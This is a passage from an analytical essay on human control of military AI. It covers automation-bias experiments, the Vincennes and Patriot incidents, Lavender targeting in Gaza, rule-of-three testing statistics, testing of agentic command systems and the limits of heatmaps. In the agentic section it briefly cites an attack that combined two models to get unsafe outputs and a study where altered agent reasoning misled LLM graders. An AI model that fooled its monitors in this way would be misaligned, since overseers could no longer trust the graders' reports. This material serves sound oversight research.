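Other experiments also give little reason to expect that explanations will help people catch more errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, reports another simulation with uncrewed vehicles. It found signs that people studied the extra information more closely when no recommendation came with it, but the information improved their decisions only when they also had a recommendation. The displays in these vehicle experiments showed inputs and scores, not the internal workings of a model that interpretability methods try to expose.

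A headquarters might instead let the software handle high-confidence cases and send the rest to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, which is where this arrangement most needs people, the gain was only 5.3 points and could easily be chance.

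Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a recommendation, or showing it only if they ask. Similar measures reduced over-reliance in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. They are worth trying, but committing to an answer first is not enough. Participants in Holbrook's study had already given an answer when the robot disagreed, and most of them changed it.

### Refusing good advice

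In the face-matching experiment, people were right 65% of the time working alone and 79% of the time with the system's help. Someone who accepted every verdict from the system would have scored 92.3%. The participants missed many of the system's errors and overruled many of its correct verdicts, although they knew how accurate it was.

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians refused correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure seems to include people who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. For the cadets, it is based on 516 trials, which is roughly the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in 44% of them). The experiment does show that the cadets were reluctant to change their minds, but it is weaker evidence of distrust in machines than the percentage suggests.

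If officers at the headquarters with 1,000 recommendations did as well as the students who saw the fuller explanation, they would stop 73 of the 100 bad strikes and refuse 81 of the 900 good ones. If they caught errors only as often as the inexperienced radiologists, they would stop about 20 bad strikes. This range is wide enough that a ministry cannot assume its own reviewers are near the top, though neither figure is a forecast, because the students and radiologists did not review real targets.

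The students took about 11 seconds to make a correct decision. A quick review can evidently catch many mistakes if the reviewer has practised and the mistakes are common and visible on the screen. The students also learned after every mission whether they had been right, whereas officers who approve strikes may never find out.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew.

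Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17 a.m. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the ship's data tapes recorded a steady climb on a nearly constant heading. The aircraft's transponder sent a Mode III code throughout. Both civilian and military aircraft use that mode, so the code did not prove the plane was an airliner. But crew members began to report a Mode II code, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The fact-checking site Snopes notes that every console showed Mode III and none showed Mode II.

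The crew of the Vincennes sent seven warnings, four on a military emergency frequency and three on a civilian one, and heard no reply. They did not try the air traffic control frequencies that an airliner's pilots were most likely to answer. The Vincennes fired about seven minutes after the aircraft took off. The ship's captain had known of it as a possible threat for less than four minutes.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first gave the public an account of the flight that the official inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later contradicted. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the two versions.

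| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | more than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | outside the usual air corridor | inside the corridor |

The Vincennes incident fits under-reliance on machines better than over-reliance, though people often cite it as a warning about trusting them. The crew had accurate data on the aircraft's climb and its code, but under stress they concluded that it was a fighter. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. That is slightly too strong if the consoles showed only a code that military aircraft also use.

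The display may have made that easier. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy planned afterwards to change how its cruisers showed critical information on approaching targets, and to test Aegis operators psychologically for combat. With these remedies, the Navy assumed that a better supported crew could make the right decision in the same few minutes.

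There is some evidence for that assumption. The crew of another American ship, the USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and identified it as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. This shows that the data and the time could be enough for a calmer crew that did not feel threatened, but not that the Vincennes' crew could have done the same in the middle of a gunfight.

### The Patriot shootings, 2003

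During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people after initial errors by the weapon system itself.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery's crew. They sent an electronic query to check whether it was friendly and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, and fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's two crew members. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, according to the summary, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

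On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, killing its pilot, after the system misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how an order to ready the launchers led to a launch because the battery was in auto-fire mode. The people who gave the order may have thought they could still decide whether to fire.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootings as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisation that defaulted to the automated settings. In the Tornado case, a person in the loop approved the shot. Under the informed-judgement reading, meaningful control requires more than approval, and it is hard to see how this crew could have met that standard. The screen and the silent transponder both indicated a threat, and if the computer had been right, a minute's delay might have killed them. Better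 classification rules, or a working link to someone with another radar picture, would have helped them more than a reminder to use their own judgement.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched the characteristics of a militant, and at one point it listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Intelligence officers said the military knew the system was only 90% accurate, yet they spent only seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. One source, quoted in The Conversation, said he "would invest 20 seconds for each target" and described himself as a rubber stamp. The sources were anonymous, and Fortune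 could not verify their claims.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. The Guardian published its full statement in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the statement's main claim, that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The statement also says that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. In a longer account of its data technologies, the IDF adds that operational commanders, not tools, approve strikes, and that its procedures forbid strikes on a whole category of people without assessing each strike.

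Both sides could be partly right, because the military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. The rule requiring an independent examination may not have been followed, and the officers' anonymous recollections do not show how common the 20-second check was. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post report, think the account of 20-second checks was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders had decided to require. If so, the important judgement came earlier, when somebody chose that threshold, and each file may or may not have been examined carefully.

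If the officers' account is accurate, the length of the check was only part of the problem. Confirming that a target is a man would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civilian with a name or phone history like a militant's, however long the officer looked. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the think tank RUSI, suggests that hurried review probably came from a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and fatigue. Of these, only automation bias is mainly about how people treat machines.

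### Whether reviewers failed or never had a chance

Review can fall short of the informed-judgement standard because a headquarters failed to meet it when it could have, or because nobody could meet it at the speed the fighting required. The remedy in the first case is more reviewers and better evidence, while the second leaves a choice between striking less and giving up the standard. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence officer described the second case, telling Middle East Eye that it was "not feasible at all" for people to check each target that the software produced.

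An army could test such a claim by planting files with known errors in the queue that experienced targeting officers review. It would keep the errors about as rare as they are in real operations. It would vary the review time at random, say 20 seconds, five minutes or half an hour, and give only some of the officers a second source, such as fresh video. Then it would count how many bad files and how many good files the officers refused.

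If officers caught many more errors with half an hour than with 20 seconds, short reviews would explain many of the missed errors. If the second source helped and the extra time did not, the need for speed would be a poor excuse for missing errors, because the headquarters could have supplied better evidence at the same pace. The claim "cannot be met" would be supported only if trained officers with the best evidence available kept missing most errors in the longest time that the situation allowed. None of the experiments above comes close to showing this. They show that people often approve a machine's mistakes in seconds, but they mostly used novices, and several gave people no independent way to check.

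A catch rate measures judgement only indirectly, so the army should also ask the officers which evidence led them to approve or refuse each file. An officer who gives the same reason for every file is probably not weighing the evidence.

The test also needs an accurate figure for the time available for review, which the attacking force often sets itself. The Patriot crew had a minute because the object they had detected, if it had been a missile, would have struck by then. A strike on a person on a target list can usually wait. Records of how long each target stayed within reach between the recommendation and the strike would show whether there was time for a longer review. If officers checked a man for 20 seconds and the strike came two days later, the fighting did not force the short review.

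An army that wanted to review every name could also find the staff. Half an hour on each of 37,000 names comes to 18,500 hours, which 100 officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in a little over three weeks. That is a lot of work, but Kahn and colleagues report that the American Maven system let 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. An army that saves that many people can assign some of them to check the results. In missile defence there is often too little time to review each target, but when lists of people are drawn up days ahead, the evidence so far fits better with armies choosing not to review each name than with their being unable to.

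## Control as testing before deployment

On the testing reading, people control a weapon by learning enough before deployment to predict and limit what it does. An engineer writes the specification, a test team measures how often the system goes wrong, a lawyer checks whether its use would be lawful, and a commander decides where and for how long to switch it on. If they all do this work well, nobody needs to review each target individually.

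The evidence on human review makes it attractive to read control as testing before deployment. A test team has months rather than the seconds a reviewer gets, can try the same case many times, and knows the right answer.

"Predict" and "limit" are separate requirements, though. If the Israeli military knew that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, it could predict that roughly 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, but that knowledge alone did not reduce the number of errors. Under the testing reading, an army has control only if it acts on what it learns, by fixing the system, restricting its use or refusing to field it.

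### Embedded human judgement

Lena Trabucco develops the idea behind this reading most fully in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. She describes human control as a series of "distributed, embedded human judgments" made by developers, commanders and operators over a system's whole life.

Developers make decisions with legal consequences when they choose the machine-learning technique, collect and clean the training data, and design the screen. A system that learned from unrepresentative data may repeatedly misidentify the same kind of vehicle, and this problem of distinction exists long before the system is used in war. Trabucco wants lawyers involved from the start because otherwise engineers settle legal questions without realising it.

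Commanders decide whether to use the system, and they can confine it to an area, a class of military objectives or a period of time. Trabucco thinks these constraints can have more effect than a last-minute intervention. Commanders need to know how and under what conditions the system fails, but they do not need to write code, just as they are not expected to know the physics of a bullet. Operators guide the system, observe it and terminate engagements that go wrong. In her view, they have, in some ways, the least control of anyone involved, although they are seen in public debate as the main safeguard.

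Her earlier article for the Modern War Institute gives examples of how early decisions shape later ones. A weapon that attacks on the open sea or in an empty desert poses much less risk to civilians than the same weapon in a city, so a planner can greatly reduce the risk in advance by choosing where to use it. An operator may respond differently to a screen that reports a 95% probability that the target is an enemy than to one that stresses the 5% chance that it is not, so the screen's designer can influence the operator's decision months in advance.

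Trabucco also argues there that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, only that weapons and their use comply with its rules. If a weapon passes its legal review, she sees little reason to think that the law also demands meaningful human control.

A ministry that cites her to argue that good testing makes review unnecessary goes further than she does. She wants judgement at every stage, admits that no testing can predict every outcome, and in the earlier article declines to say that the stages together amount to control. The testing reading draws on her premise that a decision made in a laboratory can be a human judgement about the use of force.

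*Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, suggests how defenders of that premise might deal with the dignity objection. It proposes that if people find it wrong to kill without human involvement, states could recognise a minimum level of involvement as a separate requirement and stop treating it as a question about control. An engineer can accept that no number of trials will satisfy someone who thinks the man in the car is owed a decision by another person, and still say that the system is under control.

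### From requirements to retesting

Suppose an army wants a drone that searches for rocket lorries and attacks them without human approval. Someone must first write requirements that define what counts as a rocket lorry, what counts as a mistake and how many mistakes are acceptable. A test team can check "at most one wrong strike in 1,000" but not "minimise civilian harm". Setting that limit is a moral choice made in a technical document, and a company's employees may help to make it. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) examines how American software suppliers approach the law of armed conflict when they build autonomous combat systems.

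The next step is verification, in which engineers check whether the drone does what the requirements describe. They run parts of the software separately, replay recorded video and simulate thousands of flights. This finds coding errors cheaply, but it cannot find a mistake in the requirements. If whoever wrote the requirements forgot that local farmers carry irrigation pipes on flatbed lorries, a drone that attacks every lorry with long tubes on the back will still pass verification.

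Trials in realistic conditions are supposed to catch errors like the pipes. The army flies the drone over ground similar to where it expects to fight, in dust and rain and with jammed radio links, while ordinary soldiers operate it and another unit plays the enemy. If the system only recommends targets, the officers who approve them have to take part too. If the officers at the headquarters with 1,000 recommendations did as well as the students in the vehicle experiment, the headquarters would carry out 819 good strikes and 27 wrong ones, an error rate of about 3%, whereas a trial of the software alone would have shown an error rate of 10%.

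Lawyers then carry out a legal weapon review, ideally after following the design from the beginning. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Trabucco points out that lawyers cannot do this for an AI-enabled weapon without examining how its developers built it. Passing the review shows that a weapon has lawful uses, but not that any particular attack will be one of them. This weakens her suggestion that the law requires no further human control after a successful review.

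It is also less clear whether software that recommends targets needs a review at all, because it does not fire anything. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, favours treating the kill chain itself (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system. That would make it harder for an army to test its drones thoroughly while barely testing its target lists.

In the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports. Like an officer's review, senior review is valuable if the reviewers can refuse. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense, which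 also quoted a statement implying that no programme had yet had to go through it. Later Pentagon statements were vaguer. Either no weapon had met the criteria by early 2023 or every one that did had received a waiver, and these possibilities have very different implications for how much control the review provides.

Operating limits allow a commander to use a system only in conditions where its test results apply. For example, a drone might be allowed to search for targets in one valley until dusk and make at most four attacks. If the drone performs worse than expected, the limit on attacks also limits the damage.

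How well a limit on a weapon works depends on what enforces it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous in the field. An order can quickly lift that kind of limit. If the army tested the weapon only with an operator approving each shot, it would then be using the weapon in a mode nobody had tested. A limit built into a drone's navigation software is harder to remove quickly. This is usually an advantage, but it becomes a problem when the enemy moves outside the area where the drone is allowed to operate.

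The last step is to repeat the earlier ones whenever something changes. Trabucco wants commanders to oversee the testing of updates and, where necessary, new legal reviews of systems that have changed substantially. A new engine is easy to recognise as a substantial change, but retraining learned software on a few hundred extra images may also alter how the drone classifies vehicles that appear in none of them. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to how much testing it needs.

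### What a clean record proves

Suppose the army runs 300 trials and the drone never attacks anything it should leave alone. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a system that fails rarely can get through 300 trials by luck. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, and the trials are independent, then

chance of n trials without a failure = (1 − p)ⁿ.

A drone with a failure rate of 1% would have a clean record after 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). With a rate of 2% it would manage this only about once in 430 attempts. Statisticians usually rule out the rates under which so good a result would have had less than a 5% chance. To find the limit they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, which gives

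95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is the "rule of three". The medical paper *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes it from a 1983 article in which the statistician Hanley asked whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. The paper was written for surgeons, who might otherwise call an operation safe because none of their first few patients had died.

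| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong strikes per 1,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 0.1 |

Showing that a system is ten times safer takes ten times as many trials, so testing can expose a bad system much faster than it can prove a good one. The headquarters software that made 1,000 recommendations is wrong 10% of the time, so 30 trials with known answers would have had about a 96% chance of revealing at least one error, without anyone having to open a file during the battle. But to show that no more than one strike in 1,000 will be wrong, an army needs about 3,000 trials without an error. It would have to run most of them in simulation or on recorded data, because few armies can afford to fire 3,000 missiles at a range.

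If the system fails once during testing, the army needs about 473 trials, not 300, to show a failure rate below 1%. Fixing the fault, discarding the old results and starting again is legitimate if the fix worked. If it did not, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure on each restart, so a contractor that keeps restarting will eventually pass.

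The bound is also easy to misread as a limit on failures in later use. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against taking three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of those failures. If the drone's true rate of wrong strikes is 1%, it will make three on average in its first 300 attacks, but more than three in about a third of such campaigns.

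### Independent and representative

The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the use that follows. Armies can easily violate both conditions without noticing.

First, the trials may not be independent. Suppose the 300 trials are images from 10 flights, 30 from each. If the light, dust and camera angle on a flight determine whether the drone gets its images right, the drone will tend to get all 30 right or all 30 wrong, and the army has something closer to 10 independent trials than to 300. Ten trials without an error give an upper bound of about 26%.

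A test can also be unrepresentative in a way that is hard to notice. For example, a drone might attack 95% of the rocket lorries it sees and, by mistake, 1% of the civilian ones. At a test range with 500 of each, it would attack 475 rocket lorries and five civilian ones, so about 1% of its strikes would be wrong. If the army then sent it to a province with 50 rocket lorries and 10,000 civilian ones, it would attack 47 or 48 rocket lorries and 100 civilian ones, so about two-thirds of its strikes would be wrong. The drone would be the same, and the test team would have correctly reported how it behaves towards each kind of lorry, but the share of wrong strikes depends on how many of each kind are on the road.

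This is one reason this reading of control has to include operating limits. If the commander confines the drone to a military road closed to civilians, the same 1% does little harm. The testers can't know that road in advance, so somebody has to judge, close to the time of use, how the test results apply there.

Adversaries cause a different kind of trouble from rare surgical complications because they choose what the system sees. After a few losses, an enemy will start to move its rockets in bakery vans. Either the drone then stops finding them, or somebody changes the software to look for bakery vans, in which case the 3,000 clean trials were of a system no longer in use. Trabucco also concedes that opponents adapt, which in her account leaves commanders to balance the remaining uncertainty against what the operation needs.

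The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, listed human error, coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyberattacks among the causes of unintended engagements. Repeated trials can estimate how often coding errors cause failures. A similar estimate for cyberattacks would be hard to interpret, because an attack that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same software at about the same time.

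The 3,000 trials are still useful because they show what the system does in conditions like those of the test. Most armies know less than that about their own officers. But applying the figure to a different place, enemy or version of the software requires an argument for why it should still hold.

### Systems that plan their own steps

That argument is much harder to make for agentic AI, which pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own tools and sources, and remembers what happened before. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched "Agent Network", in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

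*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a promise could rest on. Command and control is the exercise of a commander's authority over forces. The researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and concluded that agentic systems weaken all of them.

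| What testers assume | How an agentic system can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort its behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two troop reassignments look alike, but one leaves the main force exposed |
| They know what inputs it will receive | It decides while running which sources to consult |
| They know what it connects to | Tools, platforms and further agents join after certification |
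| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small early differences grow |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| Its objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities, and a sensible change can look the same as a misunderstanding |
| Tested parts predict the whole | Subordinate agents produce plans that are sound separately and contradict each other |
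| An operator can understand it and step in in time | It is opaque, changes as it runs and works faster than the operator can follow |

The fourth and fifth rows undermine the rule of three directly. The paper's example is an agent that maintains a picture of the sea around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. The agent doesn't mark which parts are observations and which are its own inferences, so the relieving officer can't tell them apart. After a month, it is acting on a store of inferences that was empty when the testers examined it. No rule calls for a retest, because no one has changed the software. Freezing the memory would keep the test results valid, but it would also remove the feature the navy wanted the agent for.

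Testing the components one by one helps less than it would with an engine. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. The experiment involved deliberate misuse of two models, not a military system, but it shows that components that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined.

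A team that wants to examine the steps an agent took, as well as its final answer, soon has more records than people can read. Language models can grade the records instead. But in one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use such graders to decide what people should review, not to certify a system.

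Testers think they can still establish fairly narrow things, and only as the methods mature. A test team might show that an agent is reliable for one task in one setting, such as recommending which depot supplies which unit. It might also measure how much the results vary between identical runs, or install a separate checker that compares each action with written rules and blocks violations before they take effect. Some evidence will come only from actual use. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified, give it some of the same live inputs, and track how far the agent in service drifts from it. The evidence would then be valid only for a limited time, and somebody would have to keep deciding whether to field the system.

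The study analysed documents and did not test any systems. It infers the strain on each assumption from how agents work and how testers describe their methods, and classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The study therefore gives no reason to call any particular system unreliable, but it does give good reason to doubt a general statement that an agentic system "has been tested" unless the statement specifies for which task, with what memory and up to what date.

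The assumption in the last row of the table, which Richard and colleagues call "supervisability", matters most for the dispute between the readings. They identified it but did not assess whether anyone can restore it. It is a property of the operator and the system together, so measuring it takes experiments with people, which their collection of practices did not cover. It also takes a stable baseline, because nobody can tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much without knowing how good the agent currently is. They describe supervisability as the largest gap. They write that until criteria exist for how much understanding and time an operator needs, the promise of human oversight rests on an operator being present, not on evidence that the operator oversees anything.

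This makes it awkward to defend the testing reading by pointing to a supervisor, or the informed-judgement reading by pointing to a test. Even the measured rate at which officers catch planted errors goes out of date if the agent's memory changes its behaviour, because last month's figure was measured with an agent that behaved somewhat differently.

### Can earlier judgement stand in for later judgement?

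These difficulties are practical, and better methods may reduce them. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, raises an objection that more trials would not answer. It concerns the use of agents built on large language models for "data fusion" (combining reports from drones, radars, intercepted calls and patrols into one account of what is happening) or for managing a battle based on that account. She does not claim to know how far armies have got with such agents, and argues from official plans and from how well the agents suit the work.

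She picks out four features that make these agents useful. They take the initiative, for instance by sending another drone to look when the evidence is unclear, and they decide when to consult a person. They interpret messy material and plain-language orders. They break a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorder them as things change. They also draw on memory, so they may respond differently to the same scene at different times. In each case, the software now makes a choice that an analyst or a commander used to make.

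Her argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Whatever else human control requires, human judgement must be a key part of the explanation and the justification of why this target was struck.
2. Which target an army strikes depends largely on how someone or something selected and interpreted the data.
3. If an agent does the selecting and interpreting, neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's sufficiently explain the result.
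4. So an army that uses such agents for this work does not have the human judgement that control requires, at least in that part of the process.

Davidovic considers the reply that people exercised judgement when they developed and tested the agent. She agrees that a human need not decide at every step. But she thinks a judgement made too far from the strike no longer serves its purposes, such as making strikes safer or making someone responsible for them. She thinks the judgements made in developing and testing these agents are too far removed.

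She also finds a final human approval inadequate. She compares it to a prosecutor charging an innocent man because a police officer withheld the man's alibi. The prosecutor brought the charge, but the officer's choice of evidence explains it. A military officer who approves a strike based on the information an agent selected is in the prosecutor's position, except that there is no police officer to question.

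Defenders of the testing reading can reply that armies have relied on prior judgement for generations. A pressure mine detonates under anyone heavy enough, perhaps months after a soldier buried it. A sensor-guided shell selects which vehicle to hit. Nobody assesses the individual target in either case. If prior judgement is never enough for human control, neither weapon was ever under human control, and few military lawyers would accept that about the shell.

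The answer counts against anyone who says that judgement must always come at the moment of attack, but less against Davidovic, who does not say this. A mine acts on what Elizabeth Minor and Richard Moyes, in a chapter of a volume from FUNAG, a Brazilian foreign-policy foundation, call a "target profile". A mine's profile is a simple, fixed rule, and the soldier who lays the mine knows it. If the mine kills a man, it is because he stepped on the spot the soldier chose. The soldier's judgement therefore explains the death, even though it was made early and may have been terrible.

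A language-model agent ordered to "find the truck with the hostage" has no such profile until it creates one. It may treat a scrap of blue cloth as relevant, or give less weight to a camera that failed last week. The developer did not choose these criteria, and the commander has not seen them. The comparison with mines therefore supports prior judgement only where people fixed the criteria in advance, and these agents can operate without such criteria.

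Mines are also an uncomfortable precedent for relying on testing. They are among the most predictable weapons, yet most states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because they go on killing civilians after the fighting ends. The soldier who lays a mine can predict what it will do but not whom it will harm. Both a mine and a shell that searches for a target can apply a fixed rule, but a shell that searches one field for a minute is much easier to defend than a mine that stays active there for twenty years, because the shell has tighter operating limits.

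An ordinary image classifier, a program that learned from examples to recognise rocket lorries, falls between the mine and the agent. Nobody can state its rule in a sentence, so a developer's intention explains its behaviour less well than it explains a mine's, though looking inside the model may help. But the classifier stays the same unless someone retrains it, and testers can measure its errors. Davidovic thinks that human engagement and control can meaningfully reduce the safety risks of object-recognition systems. Her objection is narrower than her title suggests, and it does not rule out understanding control as testing before deployment for many weapons.

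A defender should challenge her first premise. Suppose trials show that an agent picks the target its commander would have picked 999 times in 1,000. For those 999 strikes, "the commander wanted rocket lorries destroyed, and this was one" seems a good explanation, whatever went on inside the software. People explain the actions of well-trained soldiers in the same way. But that explanation fails for the one wrong strike. The only human judgement left to cite is somebody's decision to accept an error rate of one in 1,000, which explains why a strike hit the wrong target but not why it hit this particular family.

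Whether testing before deployment gives enough control depends on what the control is for. A health ministry that approves a vaccine with a known rate of fatal reactions controls its programme in a recognisable sense, although it cannot say who will die. But Article 36 asked for control "over individual attacks", which a known failure rate does not provide. Nobody yet has such a rate for an agent whose behaviour keeps changing, so the best defence of testing as a form of control relies on the kind of evidence that Richard and colleagues found missing.

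Davidovic regards a ban on these agents as unrealistic and still calls for testing, with new methods that include trials of people and machines together. She also wants the control software to include parts that no language model interprets. But she refuses to call the result human judgement, and thinks that insisting on a nominal human role is "window dressing" that distracts from making the systems safer.

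Her uninterpreted rules resemble the separate checker that Richard and colleagues propose, and they would give an agent some of the predictability that is the mine's one virtue. A person can write "never strike south of the river" or "never release a weapon without a named officer's approval" before deployment, test whether the checker enforces the rule, and know that the agent's memory will not change it. This works for rules about places, times and permissions, but not for "never strike a civilian", because the checker would first have to identify who is a civilian.

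## What interpretability can add

Counting a drone's mistakes in a test shows how often it goes wrong there, but not why. If the cause is peculiar to the test site, the error rate may be different elsewhere. Interpretability researchers look for the cause inside the model. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says that interpretability "serves as the basis" of meaningful human control. Whether it can serve as that basis depends on who needs the explanation and when.

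### One misidentified lorry

Suppose a drone's radar classifier labels a farmer's flatbed lorry carrying irrigation pipes as a rocket lorry, and an officer approves the strike. "Explaining" that label could mean several things.

Before approving, the officer might have seen an explanation on the screen, such as a bright overlay on the pipes. This helps satisfy the informed-judgement reading if it gives the officer a reason to doubt the label. An officer who knows the local farms might see the pipes highlighted and ask for video.

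Months earlier, engineers might have examined the classifier and found that it responds to long parallel tubes on any vehicle. That finding would support human control in the testing sense, even though it isn't about this farmer, because the army could then retrain the classifier, refuse to field it or keep it away from farmland.

After the strike, investigators need a record of the radar image, the exact version of the software, its output and what the officer saw. This record serves the investigation reading even if it explains nothing by itself, because investigators can use it to run the same classifier on the same image, erase the pipes and see whether the label changes. If an update has overwritten the software, they can't run this test, and a saved picture of the overlay is a poor substitute.

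General requirements for AI can easily conflate understanding a system with tracking what it did. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025), for example, describes a requirement that people can have an AI system's decisions "understood and tracked". An army could keep perfect logs of a system that nobody understands. It could also understand a system thoroughly without knowing which image it processed on a particular night.

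### Heatmaps

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, one common method calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would change the model's score for "rocket lorry". Software then colours the areas with the largest effect to make a heatmap. In principle, a heatmap could show that the label depended on the pipes, or on the field behind the lorry.

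A heatmap may highlight whatever stands out. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a faint watermark to some of the pictures. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so a network could use it as a clue. In another, half of each had it, so it was useless. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in both versions. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. Pipes have sharp edges, so they might be highlighted on the officer's screen even if the classifier had relied on something else.

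A heatmap can also fail to warn of a wrong decision. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and in Vietnam, with 303,768 decisions per network. They measured how far each heatmap concentrated on the chest and asked whether this helped to detect wrong decisions. They scored detection by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Adding the heatmap measure to the network's own confidence never raised the AUROC by more than 0.011. For one network, more concentrated heatmaps went with slightly more errors at the first hospital and with fewer in Vietnam. A radiologist might learn more from a heatmap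 than this single measure captures, but an army that moved its drones to a new province would likewise not know whether more concentrated heatmaps went with more errors there or fewer.

Both networks' heatmaps had passed a standard check, in which researchers replace a network's learned weights with random ones and see whether the heatmap changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such checks as necessary but not sufficient, because an uninformative method can also pass them.

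### Changing the image

Engineers can often learn more by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle in every image from two public radar collections before training and testing a network. The network still identified the correct vehicle type 73.3% of the time among ten military types (10% by guessing) and 63.3% of the time among 40 civilian types (2.5% by guessing).

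Those figures show that the ground around a vehicle predicted its type, but they don't show whether an ordinary network uses the ground. Testing networks in new scenes provides better evidence. A network trained on whole images of two simple scenes was right 96.8% of the time in those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time in three cluttered scenes it had not seen. A network that was given only the vehicles got 30.8% in the new scenes. The background therefore caused some of the first network's errors, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost.

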